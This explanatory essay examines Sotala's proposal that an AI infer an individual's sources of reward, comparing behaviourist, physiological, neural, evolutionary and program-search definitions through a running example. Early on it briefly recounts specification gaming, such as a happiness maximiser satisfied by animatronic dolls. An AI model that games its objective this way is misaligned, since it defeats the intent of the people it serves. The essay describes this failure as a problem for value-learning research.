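# Can an AI learn what rewards a particular person? Inferring reward sources from behaviour and questions

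## What is the proposal to let an AI find a person's sources of reward?

A value learner is an AI system that infers what a person values and acts on the result. AI safety researchers took up the idea because they doubted that anyone could write human values down as a formal goal. But a value learner still needs a specification of what to look for, and nobody has a complete list of what rewards people. Kaj Sotala addressed this problem in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (2016), using terms from reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent learns from reward. He suggested that once people had defined what counts as a source of reward, an AI could begin by finding the things that reward a particular person.

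### Why a list written in advance falls short

In *The Value Learning Problem* (2015), Nate Soares argues against specifying the goal by hand. He considers a scheme Hibbard published in 2001, which would train a simple system to recognise happiness from faces, voices and body language, then build a powerful system that maximises the happiness the first one recognises. Soares points out that the easiest way to score well on that goal is to manufacture vast numbers of small animatronic dolls that set off the recogniser. The goal depends on the number of happy-looking objects and not on their size or moral worth, so an optimiser will push both to whatever extreme raises the number. Engineers can forbid dolls, and then forbid drugs, but each patch rules out only one method, and the machine still maximises the same number.

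The engineers also can't rely on noticing beforehand what they left out. Soares describes an experiment in which Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillating circuit. On real hardware, the algorithm turned the tracks of its own circuit board into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby machines, a possibility the designers had never considered.

Having the AI learn the goal avoids some of this, but only if there is a standard for judging whether it has learned the goal correctly. In 2011, Daniel Dewey proposed that an agent hold a pool of possible utility functions (rules that score outcomes by desirability) and weigh each by its probability. In an earlier post, *Desiderata for a model of human values*, Sotala called this a reasonable start but very general, because it gives neither the designers nor the AI any criteria for judging whether a candidate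 function is correct.

Suppose Mira runs every evening with a friend and finds something about it rewarding. The reward may come from the friend's company, the exertion, keeping a promise, an hour's relief from worry, or several of these at once. An AI that helps plan her evenings would need to know which. If the source is company, dinner with the friend might do as well as the run, and if it is exertion, a treadmill might. The AI could not work this out from a general list of human pleasures, even a perfect one.

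### Reward, value, and working back from behaviour

In reinforcement learning, reward is the signal in an agent that marks an event as good or bad and that the agent learns from. A source of reward is a kind of event or condition that produces this signal for a given person. The reward function is the rule that assigns an amount of reward to each situation or action. The value function gives the future reward an agent can expect from a given situation. The agent has to learn this value from experience, whereas reward comes from the events themselves.

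Suppose Mira's run gives her 1 unit of reward, and that two moments lead up to it each evening. She laces her shoes, and then she steps out of the door. Neither moment is rewarding in itself, and both start with a value of 0. A standard learning rule adjusts the value of each moment $s$ once the next moment $s'$ arrives:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,[\,r + V(s') - V(s)\,]$$

$r$ is the reward received on the way, and $\alpha$ sets how far each experience moves the estimate. If $\alpha$ is one half and nothing follows the run, the first evening's run raises the value of stepping outside to 0.5. The value of lacing the shoes stays at 0, because stepping outside still had a value of 0 when Mira reached the door. On the second evening, lacing the shoes rises to 0.25 and stepping outside to 0.75. On the third, they reach 0.5 and 0.875, and over many evenings both approach 1. Value has spread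 backwards from the run to the shoes, though lacing them never produced any reward. An observer who recorded only what Mira is eager to do might well mistake lacing shoes for a source of reward.

Sotala thinks human feelings spread in the same way. He cites the clinical example of a person who fears snakes and turns down trips to the zoo, then becomes anxious about any occasion where someone might suggest one, and then about occasions that might lead to those.

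Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour. Ng and Russell posed the problem in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, assuming that the behaviour is optimal. A reward function is useful because it carries over to new conditions better than a record of actions does. In the driving example in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, IRL uses data from human drivers to estimate the weight of each feature of the situation in the reward function. Ordinary reinforcement learning can then use that function to work out how to drive.

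An algorithm can fit weights only to the features it is given. If an engineer gives it Mira's distance, speed and heart rate, it can weigh those three, but it cannot find that she runs to keep a promise. A 2015 proposal by Sezener, which Sotala compares with his own, instead searches the space of all possible programs for the one that generates a person's rewards, favouring simpler programs. Sotala worries that simplicity alone may not do enough to steer the search towards values that are plausible on other grounds. His own proposal falls somewhere between these two approaches, using a definition of "source of reward" to narrow the search.

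### What the AI would do

The proposal rests on Sotala's suggestion that a person's values are concepts that group together situations in which that person has received reward, and that these concepts come to be valued for their own sake. Each concept carries some affect, a pleasant or unpleasant feeling, and the brain may store at least part of its value function in this form. According to *New paper*, MIRI's 2016 summary, preferences therefore correspond to expected reward and do not map directly onto reward.

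A value learner built on this account would start by mapping the person's sources of reward. Sotala's examples include physical events such as food and pain, the pleasant or unpleasant side of emotional reactions, and moral intuitions, which are quick judgments of right and wrong made before any reasoning. He also mentions possible sources from self-determination theory, the psychological theory that everyone needs competence, autonomy and relatedness (connection with other people). He offers this list as an illustration and does not expect it to be comprehensive.

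Another part of his paper suggests that a list could easily miss something. Singh and colleagues simulated agents that could do nothing to improve their evolutionary fitness during the first half of their lives. The best reward function for these agents rewarded them early on for learning simple behaviours they would need later. People may find play and curiosity rewarding for a similar reason, even with no visible benefit at the time. A researcher who reasoned only from food, warmth and safety would leave them out.

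After identifying the sources of reward, the AI would map the person's concepts and the feeling attached to each. For Mira, "running", "my friend" and "a promise kept" might all carry positive affect, in amounts that depend on her condition. Sotala stresses this dependence on context. Rats usually dislike an intensely salty taste, but rats deprived of salt come to want and like it, and they start wanting it before they have tasted salt in that state. He also cites a DeepMind system that learned to play Atari games. Its internal representations placed game states of similar value close together, even when the screens looked different. Both findings fit the idea that minds organise concepts by expected reward, but the Atari result is an analogy from a game-playing network and gives little direct evidence about people.

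Based on the map of concepts, the AI would then rank outcomes for the person and for the world, "using similar mechanisms as the human brain does" when it judges how appealing they are. This is the least detailed part of the proposal, since the paper does not set out those mechanisms as a procedure. Sotala acknowledges that the rankings may conflict, because people hold contradictory values. He suggests that the AI predict how the person would settle a conflict on reflection, by modelling how people consider each party to a dilemma in turn until one side feels right.

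Some scenarios will be too unfamiliar for the map to cover. For these, the AI would estimate how much reward the person would receive from living in the new circumstances, and then how much the person would come to value those circumstances. Suppose Mira's friend moves away and a rowing club offers her a place. None of her past evenings involved rowing, but if the AI knows that exertion and company reward her, it can still make a guess about the club. To do this, it has to know what her sources of reward are, how much reward each one yields, and under what conditions.

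Sotala uses a legal example to show why a system needs the reasons behind people's preferences as well as a record of them. American law once held that a landowner controlled everything above the land to an indefinite height. When aeroplanes arrived, Congress declared the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. Sotala argues that the narrower idea of ownership took little from landowners and made air travel possible. A system given only the old preference, "ownership extends upwards without limit", could not have reached that judgement.

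Paul de Font-Reaulx describes the same obstacle in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025), calling it the value generalization problem: people care about much more than their actions can show, so an AI has to predict the rest from a limited sample. De Font-Reaulx would use the rational structure of values to infer some values from others, whereas Sotala would use simulated reward.

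### What people would still have to supply

The proposal is that people define what counts as a source of reward, and an AI then finds the sources for a particular person. Given a suitable definition, discovering an individual's sources "seems like the kind of a task that might be plausibly outsourced" to an AI.

*What is ambitious value learning?*, a later forum post, draws a similar distinction between defining the behaviour that people want from an AI and computing it. On that view, a definition may be useful even if it is hopelessly impractical to compute, because it specifies what the right answer would be. A definition of "source of reward" would have to determine whether company is one of Mira's, even if no existing method could find out. Two definitions might give different answers about her on the same evening.

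Sotala's paper defines values with some care but does not define sources of reward. Its examples are of different kinds: food is an event, a moral intuition is a judgement, and autonomy is a standing need. An AI could not tell from these examples what else counts as a source of reward, and a mistake in the definition would affect everything it then found. If the definition amounted to "whatever makes Mira look happy", a diligent search would find the sources of happy looks, and the problem of Hibbard's dolls would recur.

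### Research beforehand or discovery by the AI

An alternative is for scientists to work out what rewards people and build the answer into the AI. Sarma, Hay and Safron (2017) argue for something close to this in *AI Safety and Reproducibility*. They too envisage an AI that infers human goals by observation, and they want neuropsychology to supply the structure it starts with. A more accurate starting structure may let the AI learn from fewer examples. If the AI is already acting in the world, learning faster gives it fewer chances to do harm while it is still mistaken.

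The drawback is that the science has to be right. Sarma and colleagues note that results in several fields have replicated poorly, and that researchers still disagree about whether emotions are evolved programs or largely constructions of social inference. They mainly ask for a dedicated effort to find and replicate the results on which an account of human values would depend. Such an effort could take years and still end without consensus.

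The lists researchers have produced so far differ. *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety* (2018) offers one possible scheme, which combines seven reward systems common to all mammals (play, panic/grief, fear, rage, seeking, lust and care) with human deliberation and the products of culture. Mira's pleasure in company might belong under care or play in that scheme, and under relatedness in Sotala's. Keeping a promise has no obvious place among the seven, though it could count as a moral intuition in Sotala's scheme. Researchers have continued to argue for using neuroscience. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) cites the earlier work by Sarma and Hay and describes the aim of inferring human "loss functions", the machine learning term for quantities that training reduces, without copying human biases along with them.

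An easier approach is to name a few values and measure them. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives each named value a function that scores options by how far they promote it. For travellers who care about efficiency, the score could be the negative of the trip's duration. Anyone can inspect such a function and dispute it. But the approach covers only the values someone has thought to name. If nobody has named scenery, a traveller who takes the slow train for the view will look inefficient.

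If the AI found a person's sources of reward itself, researchers would not have to compile the exhaustive catalogue, and the method would suit people whose rewards are unusual. But the AI would need a lot of evidence about each person, such as Mira, and without a master list nobody could look up its findings to check them. Soares describes two ways that learning from examples can go wrong, and both apply here. He retells a machine learning parable about a classifier that seemed to detect tanks hidden among trees but had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones, because all the tank photographs were taken on a cloudy day. Mira's friend, her exertion and her promise also occur together every evening, so the AI could mistake one for another as the source of her reward.

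A learner should therefore notice which questions its data don't answer, and ask them. Soares doubts that it would ask about the right things. He imagines a system that spends a week asking its programmers about wind patterns and another asking about differences in elevation. By the time it asks whether happy-looking people need brains, the programmers have lost interest. Some prior knowledge of what tends to matter to people would help the AI choose its questions, so people would probably still need to do research beforehand. Sotala's existing list, though incomplete, may be enough to start the search, provided that the AI can add to it.

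How well this would work is an open question, because the eleven-page workshop paper has only one short paragraph on having the AI do the search, and it contains no algorithm for finding sources and no experiment on a real or simulated person. Sotala judged the framework not yet specific enough to make novel predictions and left that to follow-up work. When Jolene Creighton interviewed him for *How Can AI Systems Understand Human Values?* (2019), he still held that AIs would need models able to estimate human evaluations in wholly new situations, but he had turned to a different approach, which treats each person as a system of several agents.

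## What counts as a source of reward?

Sotala left "source of reward" undefined, but psychologists have argued about a closely related term for more than a century. Edward Thorndike's law of effect holds that an animal tends to repeat actions that bring about a satisfying state of affairs. Thorndike wanted to keep private feelings out of the law, so he called a state satisfying if the animal does nothing to avoid it and often acts to reach it or keep it. Later behaviourists, including B. F. Skinner, dropped satisfaction and defined a reinforcer as an event that strengthens the behaviour it follows.

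An AI could apply this definition using only a record of what Mira does. To test whether her friend's company reinforces her running, it would compare weeks when the friend comes along with weeks when the friend doesn't. If Mira runs less without her friend and more again when the friend returns, the company counts as a reinforcer, whatever Mira believes.

### Is the definition circular?

The psychologist Leo Postman, reviewing the law of effect, thought definitions of this kind left the law nearly empty. He suggested that a critic could reword it as the claim that the animal does what it does because it does it. If an experimenter can learn that food satisfies a rat only by watching the rat learn, the experimenter can't also cite that satisfaction as the cause of the learning. An AI would have the same trouble with Mira. It would conclude from her extra runs that company reinforces her,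 then cite company to explain those runs, and still have no prediction about anything else she does.

In *On the Circularity of the Law of Effect*, Paul Meehl (1950) replied that Postman had settled the matter too easily. A definition is circular if it relies on the term it is meant to explain, and a proof is circular if it assumes its conclusion. Meehl found neither fault here, because an experimenter can measure whether a response has become stronger without using the idea of reinforcement. But he agreed that there was still a problem, because every action changes something, even if only the feel of the movement. If any change that follows a strengthened action counts as its reinforcer, an experimenter will find a reinforcer after every case of learning, and no result could ever contradict the law.

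Meehl's solution begins with a Martian scientist who has never felt a need, watching a rat in a T-shaped maze. After many trials, the rat turns right nearly every time. Turning right twists its body, brings it nearer to a green wall, the North Pole and a dynamo across the campus, and puts it in a box of knotted wood with a cup of sunflower seeds. The Martian varies these one by one and finds that only the seeds matter. He also notices that they matter less on some days, and traces the difference mainly to how long ago the rat last ate.

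So far the Martian has learned a fact about only one maze. The law stops being circular when he also expects the seeds to strengthen other behaviour in other places, because that expectation could turn out to be false. William Timberlake and Valeri Farmer-Dougan (1991), in *Reinforcement in Applied Settings*, call this assumption transituational. If it holds, it would also give an AI what Sotala's proposal needs, a list of sources that carries over from one situation to the next. An AI that found that company strengthens Mira's running would predict that company will also get her to practise the piano or do her taxes.

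That expectation is often false. David Premack found that letting monkeys handle a particular object reinforced some of their responses but not others. Teachers and therapists run into the same problem when a toy that rewards a child on Monday does nothing on Tuesday. Timberlake and Farmer-Dougan describe how practitioners fall back on experience and trial and error, and they wanted a way to work out in advance what would reinforce whom. An AI that is trying not to experiment on Mira's life needs the same thing.

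### How reading can reinforce games

Premack's own answer, in *Toward Empirical Behavior Laws* (1959), was to look at activities instead of objects. He presented it as a generalisation from a few cases, not as a theory. An observer records how long someone spends on each of two activities when free to choose between them. The activity that takes up more time should then reinforce the other. For example, many six-year-olds play more than they read, so letting them play after reading should increase their reading. At one summer camp, boys brushed their teeth far more often once they had to do so before swimming.

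This is a real improvement, since the AI could watch Mira for a few free days and predict from that what would reinforce what. But the principle leaves out how much of one activity buys how much of the other. Robert Eisenberger, Michael Karpman and James Trattner (1967), in *What Is the Necessary and Sufficient Condition for Reinforcement*, found in their first experiment that the more probable activity worked as a reinforcer only when the arrangement pushed it below the level the subject would freely choose. In 1974, Timberlake and James Allison turned this idea, known as response deprivation, into a general condition. One activity reinforces another when

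$$\frac{I}{C} > \frac{O_i}{O_c}$$

$I$ is the amount of the required activity a person must do to get an amount $C$ of the other activity. $O_i$ and $O_c$ are the amounts of the two activities the person does when both are freely available.

Suppose Mira reads for 30 minutes and plays computer games for 60 on a free afternoon. The AI then requires 10 minutes of reading for every 10 minutes of games. The required ratio of reading to games is 10/10, or 1, which is greater than the free ratio of 30/60, or 0.5, so games should reinforce reading. If Mira kept to her usual 30 minutes of reading, she would earn only 30 minutes of games, half of what she would choose. She has to read more to get closer to her hour of games.

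Now the AI reverses the arrangement and asks for 30 minutes of games for every 10 minutes of reading. The required ratio of games to reading is 30/10, or 3, and the free ratio is 60/30, or 2. Since the required ratio is higher, reading should now reinforce games. Mira's usual hour of games would earn her only 20 minutes of reading, 10 fewer than she likes, so she should play more to earn the rest. Premack's principle rules this out, because reading is the activity she does less. If the AI asked for 20 minutes of games per 10 of reading, the two ratios would be equal and neither activity should reinforce the other.

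Animals and children do behave this way. Timberlake and Mark Wozny (1979), in *Reversibility of reinforcement between eating and running by schedule changes*, put hungry rats in running wheels fitted with a feeder and measured how much they ran and ate when they could do both. When the rats then had to run to get food, and their usual amount of running would have earned only a third of their usual food, they ran more. When they had to eat to use the wheel, and their usual amount of eating would have earned only a third of their usual running, they ate more.

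Timberlake and Wozny tested whether the rats ate more only because having less access to the wheel left them more time to eat. They ran sessions in which the rats had the same reduced access but did not have to eat for it, and the rats ate less than they did under the requirement. The experiment was small, with nine rats, of which only six went through every condition. But Timberlake and Farmer-Dougan report a similar result from a classroom, where children who much preferred colouring to arithmetic did extra colouring to get access to arithmetic once the teacher had made it scarce.

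On this account, whether an activity is a reward depends on how far the current situation holds a person below the amount of it they would choose. The result with those children therefore doesn't show that arithmetic rewards them more deeply than colouring does. The AI would need to know how much of each activity Mira would freely choose and how much her situation allows, and a list reading "company, exertion, games" contains neither.

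The condition suits an individual and needs no catalogue of rewards, since anything Mira does can go into the ratio. The units don't matter, so the AI could count pages instead of minutes. But her free levels apply only to the circumstances in which the AI measured them, and a wet week or a new job may change them all. Some things that may reward her, such as keeping a promise, also fit the ratio badly because it isn't clear how to measure an amount of them.

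A more serious problem is that the means to a reward can also count as reinforcers. Mira laces her running shoes once an evening. If the AI hid the shoes until she had washed the dishes, she would probably wash the dishes, and the AI would conclude that lacing shoes is a reinforcer. In behavioural terms, that conclusion would be correct. Behaviourists do distinguish secondary reinforcers, which get their power from a person's history with other reinforcers, but they need to know that history and the original reinforcers to tell which is which. An AI that starts from strengthened behaviour alone can't tell that the source of reward is the run, or something about the run, rather than the lacing.

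### Needs of the body

For eating and drinking, physiology offers a way to say where the chain stops. Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, define reward by what an event does to the body's internal balance. The body has preferred levels, or set points, for quantities such as water and temperature. Their formula first combines the distances from all the set points into a single number, the drive $D$, and then counts any reduction in the drive as reward:

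$$D(H_t)=\Big(\sum_i |h_i^{*}-h_{i,t}|^{\,n}\Big)^{1/m} \qquad r_t = D(H_t)-D(H_{t+1})$$

$h_{i,t}$ is the level of quantity $i$ at time $t$, $h_i^{*}$ is its set point, and $H_t$ stands for all the levels together. The exponents $n$ and $m$ control how steeply the drive grows with distance from the set points.

Take water alone, with $n=2$ and $m=1$, so that the drive is the squared distance from the set point. Mira comes home from her run 3 units short of water, and each glass restores 1 unit. The first glass lowers the drive from 9 to 4, a reward of 5. The second lowers it from 4 to 1, a reward of 3, and the third lowers it from 1 to 0, a reward of 1. A fourth glass takes her past the set point and raises the drive from 0 to 1, so its reward is −1. The reward from a glass of water therefore depends on her state, and an AI that knew her state could predict the reward before she drank. The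 salt-deprived rats that came to like an intensely salty taste fit the same pattern.

This definition also separates sources of reward from the means of getting them. A thirsty person may walk eagerly to the kitchen, but only the water restores their body's water balance, so the water is the source and the walk is a means. The formula would be very useful to an AI that only had to look after Mira's thirst, hunger and warmth.

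It would be much less useful for explaining her friend's company. Someone could add a quantity for company, with a set point of perhaps eight hours a week, and treat loneliness as the distance from it. But physiologists can measure water balance without watching anybody drink, and they have no comparable measurement for company. If the AI has to infer the set point from how much company Mira seeks, and then uses it to explain how much company she seeks, Postman's objection applies again. Meehl made a related complaint in 1950 about attempts to define reinforcement by the relief of inner needs. He pointed out that rats will work to turn off a light, to explore or to be near another animal, and that psychologists knew practically nothing about the physiology behind any of these. The science has advanced since then, but the formula still covers only the quantities somebody has put into it.

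### Signals in the brain

Perhaps the AI could look for a single reward signal in the brain instead of identifying each need separately. If the brain combines thirst, company and kept promises into one signal, then a source of reward is any event that produces that signal, and the AI needs a good enough recording of Mira's brain to detect it. Eren Sezener's *Inferring Human Values for Safe AGI Design* (2015) treats the existence of a single reward process as a reasonable assumption, because areas such as the striatum, deep in the brain, generate reward signals. Sotala doubts it, citing evidence that the brain has several valuation systems, although he grants that a single process could represent their combined output.

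Even with one signal, the AI could easily record the wrong thing. In the learning rule given earlier, Mira's expectations are changed by the difference $r + V(s') - V(s)$, not by the reward $r$. On her second evening, when she has laced her shoes and reaches the door, $r$ is 0, but stepping outside already has a value of 0.5, so the difference is 0.5. Months later, when she fully expects the run, it still gives her a reward of 1, but the difference is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. If the AI recorded the difference, it would identify the door as a source of reward on the second evening and miss the run once running had become a habit.

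The neuroscientist Kent Berridge distinguishes wanting, the craving for something, from liking, the pleasure of having it, and argues that the two depend on different processes in the brain. Some interventions suppress one without affecting the other. Suppose Mira reaches for her phone forty times during an evening and enjoys almost none of it. An AI would put the phone near the top of her sources of reward if it counted wanting, but near the bottom if it counted liking.

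Sotala favours liking, because wanting without liking looks more like an unwelcome compulsion than like something that matters to the person. He calls this a preliminary conjecture, and the argument is weak because it relies on a judgement about which rewards should count, when the definition was meant to find the rewards first. An objection Meehl raised long before also applies. He rejected pleasure as a definition of reinforcement partly because many human motives are unconscious or hard to put into words. If the phone gives Mira some quiet relief that she has never noticed, a definition based on the pleasure she reports would miss it. It is safer for the AI to record wanting and liking separately and leave the choice of which to serve until later.

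Defining reward as a brain signal can also cause confusion about where the source is. Patrick Butlin's *AI Alignment and Human Reward* discusses a point Andrew Barto made about standard reinforcement learning, where reward comes from outside the agent. Animals have no such input, so they have to work out how good an event is from what they see and feel, and then generate the signal themselves. In Barto's picture, the learning agent is therefore a homunculus, a little creature inside the head that receives the signal from the rest of the brain. If the signal itself were what mattered, an electrode would be a better source of reward than any friend. The AI should therefore look for the events that produce the signal in ordinary life, and treat the signal as evidence about them.

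### What evolution may have built in

Butlin distinguishes sources of reward from means to it by whether a person had to learn to value them. He proposes that a person's reward function describes their innate disposition to treat stimuli as having value for the purpose of learning. He includes "innate" because once people have learned to value something, that value affects what they learn next. After running has made lacing shoes attractive, lacing can make the shoe cupboard attractive. Without the restriction, everything Mira has ever learned to like would count as a source.

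Butlin says that food, sex and some social interactions have positive value in a normal human reward function, and that injury and illness have negative value. He excludes ice cream, books, sports and specific friendships because people have to learn to value them. For Mira, this means that neither running nor her friend is a source of reward. Some form of social contact still counts. The sense of getting better at something may also count, since Butlin cites researchers who hold that progress in learning is itself rewarding.

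An AI using this definition would not mistake shoes for a source, but it would struggle to measure anything, because Mira is an adult and every disposition it can observe in her mixes what she was born with and what has happened to her since. The promise is an example. Sotala counts moral intuitions among the sources of reward, and in the theory he relies on, Jonathan Haidt's social intuitionism, culture does much to shape them. Children may start with the capacity for many intuitions and lose the ones that the people around them never use, and immersion in a culture between about ages nine and fifteen may fix some of its norms permanently. If Mira feels bad about letting a friend down, she may have been born with that feeling or picked it up from her classmates. Sotala could count it as a source either way, while Butlin could count only the part she was born with.

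One might hope to fill in the innate part by asking what evolution would have favoured. Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto supply a formal version of that question, which Sotala adopts. They imagine an agent that can't observe its own evolutionary fitness and can only pursue the reward that its reward function gives it. The optimal reward function is the one that leads such agents to the highest expected fitness:

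$$r^{*} = \arg\max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}\,[\,F(h)\,]$$

$\mathcal{R}$ is the set of reward functions the agent could have, $h$ is the history of its life in an environment drawn from some range of environments, and $F$ is the fitness of that history. Suppose agents that find only eating rewarding leave two offspring on average, and agents that also find exploring rewarding leave three. The reward function that includes exploring is then better, even if exploring never directly provides food. The definition therefore allows play and curiosity to be sources of reward, as in the simulated childhoods that Singh and colleagues studied.

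Sotala extends the idea to emotions. Psychologists who study appraisal hold that an emotion follows from how a person evaluates an event, so two events that share no physical features can produce the same feeling. The death of a parent and the loss of a first cherished possession both bring sadness, because the person judges both to be the loss of something valued. Sotala suggests that evolution attached reward to the evaluations themselves. He cites an experiment in which Marinier and Laird gave a simple artificial agent emotions based on appraisals. It learned faster than a standard agent because it received feedback along the way and not only at the goal. Sotala's suggestion would explain how a source of reward can be open-ended. "Progress towards something I care about" could reward Mira at running, at rowing or at something nobody has invented yet, so no list of physical events would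 cover every case.

As a definition of what rewards one person, though, the optimal reward function has gaps. Which function is optimal depends on the environments in which humans evolved, how well early humans could learn and which reward functions were biologically possible, and nobody knows any of these in detail. Evolution should push a species towards the optimum, but the species may not have reached it. The formula also gives the same answer for Mira as for her friend, who may hate running. The AI could use it to decide which hypotheses to take seriously at the start, but not to choose between them for Mira.

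Gopal Sarma and Nick Hay (2016), in *Mammalian Value Systems*, propose such a starting point. *Empirical Law from Science and Human Behavior*, taken from Skinner's writings, explains that people can often guess what rewards someone else because they have roughly surveyed what rewards them, but the guess succeeds only if they resemble the other person. An AI can't assume such a resemblance. Sarma and Hay would have it begin instead with the seven mammalian systems mentioned earlier, which come from Jaak Panksepp and Lucy Biven's work in affective neuroscience, the study of how brains produce emotion. Sarma and Hay don't claim that these systems amount to human values, which also depend on cognition and culture.

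They illustrate the benefit with two friends choosing a restaurant. One wants Indian food and the other wants Italian, and they seem stuck until it turns out that the first likes spicy food and the second wants noodles, so a Thai restaurant suits both. The AI that plans Mira's evenings is looking for a similar discovery, because a deeper description of what rewards her would reveal options that neither she nor the AI had considered.

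It is less clear what the AI could learn about Mira from the seven systems. Besides care or play, her friend's company could bring relief from the panic/grief system, which drives mammals to seek each other out. Even knowing which system is active would not settle whether an experience is good or bad. Sarma and Hay note that seeking can bring positive or negative emotions, and that rage, usually unpleasant, can come with a feeling of triumph when the animal wins. *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety*, their later paper with Adam Safron, adds a layer of reward systems that only humans have, with family membership, group affiliation and storytelling as examples. A promise to a friend may belong in that layer. But the need for another layer two years later is a reason to treat the list as a set of first guesses. Sarma and Hay suggest that, once the methods exist,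 researchers could check the list by inferring goals from large collections of animal and human videos and seeing how far the two sets of goals overlap.

### Searching every program

Sezener's search through all possible programs uses no psychology. He models a person as a reward mechanism joined to a decision-making mechanism, either of which can be any program. He favours simpler programs by using Solomonoff's universal prior, which gives a program of $\ell$ bits a weight of roughly $2^{-\ell}$.

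The search covers anything Mira could find rewarding, provided that a computer could represent it. But when two programs fit her evenings equally well, the AI's preference between them depends entirely on their length. For example, one program might produce reward when her heart rate is above 140, and another when her friend is beside her. Comparing a number with 140 takes very little code, while recognising a particular person takes a lot. If the heart-rate program is only 10 bits shorter, the AI will consider it $2^{10}$, or about a thousand, times more probable. It would conclude that Mira runs for the exertion, even though her behaviour fits both explanations equally well.

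Enough evidence about evenings when she runs alone could change that conclusion. But more evidence of the same kind wouldn't solve a further problem with the search. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) shows that a preference for simplicity can't by itself separate what a person wants from how badly they plan. Sotala also points out that Sezener's equation is incomputable, so any real AI would have to approximate it. Even if the AI found the right program, that program might be a long calculation that turns observations into numbers, with no part that anyone could recognise as representing company or a promise.

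### Sotala's eight criteria

Sotala compared his own framework with Sezener's on eight criteria. He used the first four to judge whether a model of human values is correct, and the rest to judge whether it would help someone build a value learner.

| Criterion | Sotala's framework | Sezener's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Psychologically realistic | Draws on research into emotion and morality, but leaves out much unemotional reasoning and most neuroscience | Allows realistic and unrealistic models alike |
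| Compatible with individual variation | Different rewards give people different values | Covers a vast range, since any program may serve |
| Testable | Not yet specific enough for new predictions | Too general for new predictions |
| Integrated with existing theories | Moderately | Could take them in, but so far contains none |
| Suited to modelling every kind of value | Any concept a person has can be a value | Any computable value fits, but simplicity may not lead the search to plausible ones |
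| Suited to internal conflicts and higher-order desires | Partly: the wish to quit a drug becomes bad feeling about being a user | A single total reward seems to leave no room for conflict |
| Suited to changing values | Values change as the brain updates its expectations | Possible in principle, but the right function is hard to find |
| Suited to extending values to new situations | The AI simulates how much reward the person would get there | No obvious way |

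Sotala added the criteria and the comparison after an anonymous reviewer noticed that the paper had no evaluation, and he is fairly critical of his own framework. He admits that it does not fully explain why people act against their own higher-order desires, as addicts do. He also says it would not have predicted the finding that less emotional people tend to make more utilitarian judgements in moral dilemmas. A rival family of theories, which gives deliberate reasoning its own role, did predict this.

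The criteria had changed within a year. The earlier *Desiderata for a model of human values* also lists eight, but they include usefulness for AI safety engineering and an account of how values drive behaviour, and there is no separate criterion for variation between people. One of the verdicts changed too. Sotala first read Sezener's reward function as essentially unchanging, but by 2016 he accepted that it could give the same observation different rewards at different times. Such changes are reasonable in early work, but they suggest that the scores are judgements about ideas that were still changing.

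Most of the credit in the table is for what a framework could represent. This is a weak test, because even a framework that rules nothing out is compatible with individual variation. The testability row better distinguishes definitions that work from those that rule nothing out, and neither proposal passes it. The behavioural definitions that Sotala does not consider do much better on testability. Response deprivation does not address higher-order desires or new technology, but Timberlake and Wozny used it to predict that a rat would eat in order to run, and then observed this behaviour.

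### What a usable definition must do

To find Mira's sources of reward, the AI needs a definition that lets it predict the result of a test before running it. "Company rewards her" is too vague for that, but "She has had less company this week than she usually chooses, so she will accept dinner tonight in place of the run" could be proved wrong that evening. Response deprivation and the set-point formula both give predictions of this kind, which depend on the person's current state and circumstances, so a usable definition would have to state the conditions under which each source is rewarding.

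The answer must also be specific to Mira. The AI can use knowledge of mammals, or of what evolution would have favoured, to decide where to look first, but it must be able to revise those initial guesses if evidence from her own evenings contradicts them.

Some of that evidence will point to a source that nobody has listed. To notice this, the AI could reserve some probability for an unlisted source. Suppose it puts 90% on the listed sources (company, exertion and the promise) and 10% on an unlisted one. Then roadworks force Mira and her friend onto a different route of the same length, and she stops running. If her stopping had a 5% chance under the listed sources and a 50% chance under an unlisted one, the probability of an unlisted source rises from 10% to about 53%. The AI can now tell that its list is probably incomplete, though not that she loved the view of the river.

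Separating sources from means is the hardest of these demands. The learning rule suggests testing which things keep their value when nothing follows from them. Suppose a flood closes the path, and each evening Mira still laces her shoes and steps outside but can't run. With the same learning rate of one half, the value of stepping outside falls from 1 to 0.5 after the first evening, then to 0.25 and 0.125. The value of lacing the shoes stays at 1 after the first evening, then falls to 0.75 and 0.5. A means loses its value once it no longer leads to a reward, whereas a run would still give her a reward of 1 even if nothing followed from it.

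Sotala believes that some things become valued for their own sake and keep their appeal after the original reward has gone. Mira may have taken up running purely for her friend's company, yet ten years later she may happily run alone. Running is now one of her sources of reward if the test is whether its appeal lasts, but it can never be one under Butlin's definition. The AI can use the test of lasting appeal to plan her evenings next month, since how she came to love running matters little for that. But to guess whether she would come to love rowing, it needs to know what made her love running.

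## Would a list of someone's reward sources tell an AI what that person values?

Suppose the AI has correctly listed what rewards Mira (company, exertion and getting better at things) and under what conditions. She asks it whether to take a better job in a city where she knows nobody. The list would help the AI predict how much she would enjoy her first months there. But whether she should take the job depends on what she values, and researchers disagree about how closely her values follow from what rewards her.

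### How reward might turn into value

Sotala describes values as concepts that became associated with feelings through past rewards. His account also covers situations that lead to a reward without being rewarding themselves. If four different situations each lead to the same rewarding one, he expects the brain to group the four under a single concept.

As evidence that such feelings matter, he cites a study in which high-school students' feelings about mental images of health-related behaviours predicted how much they engaged in those behaviours. In a survey of American adults, the feelings people associated with nuclear power predicted their support for it independently of their general worldview. Both studies link feelings about a concept to attitudes or behaviour, but neither shows that past rewards produced those feelings, which is the part of the account that would make a list of reward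 sources useful.

Even if the account is right, the list would be incomplete, because some values outlast the reward that produced them. Suppose Mira's grandfather used to praise her for mending things. He died years ago, but she still feels that a decent person repairs a bicycle before buying another. His praise can't appear on a list of what rewards her today, so the AI would need her history to explain the value.

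Two people with the same reward sources could also end up with different values. Sotala suggests that when someone thinks through a dilemma, the intuitions on the losing side may weaken. If those intuitions also bear on a second dilemma, the order in which the person faces them could determine which values they end up with. Mira might decide early on that keeping promises matters more than rest, while her friend, rewarded by the same things, faces the question in a bad year and decides the opposite.

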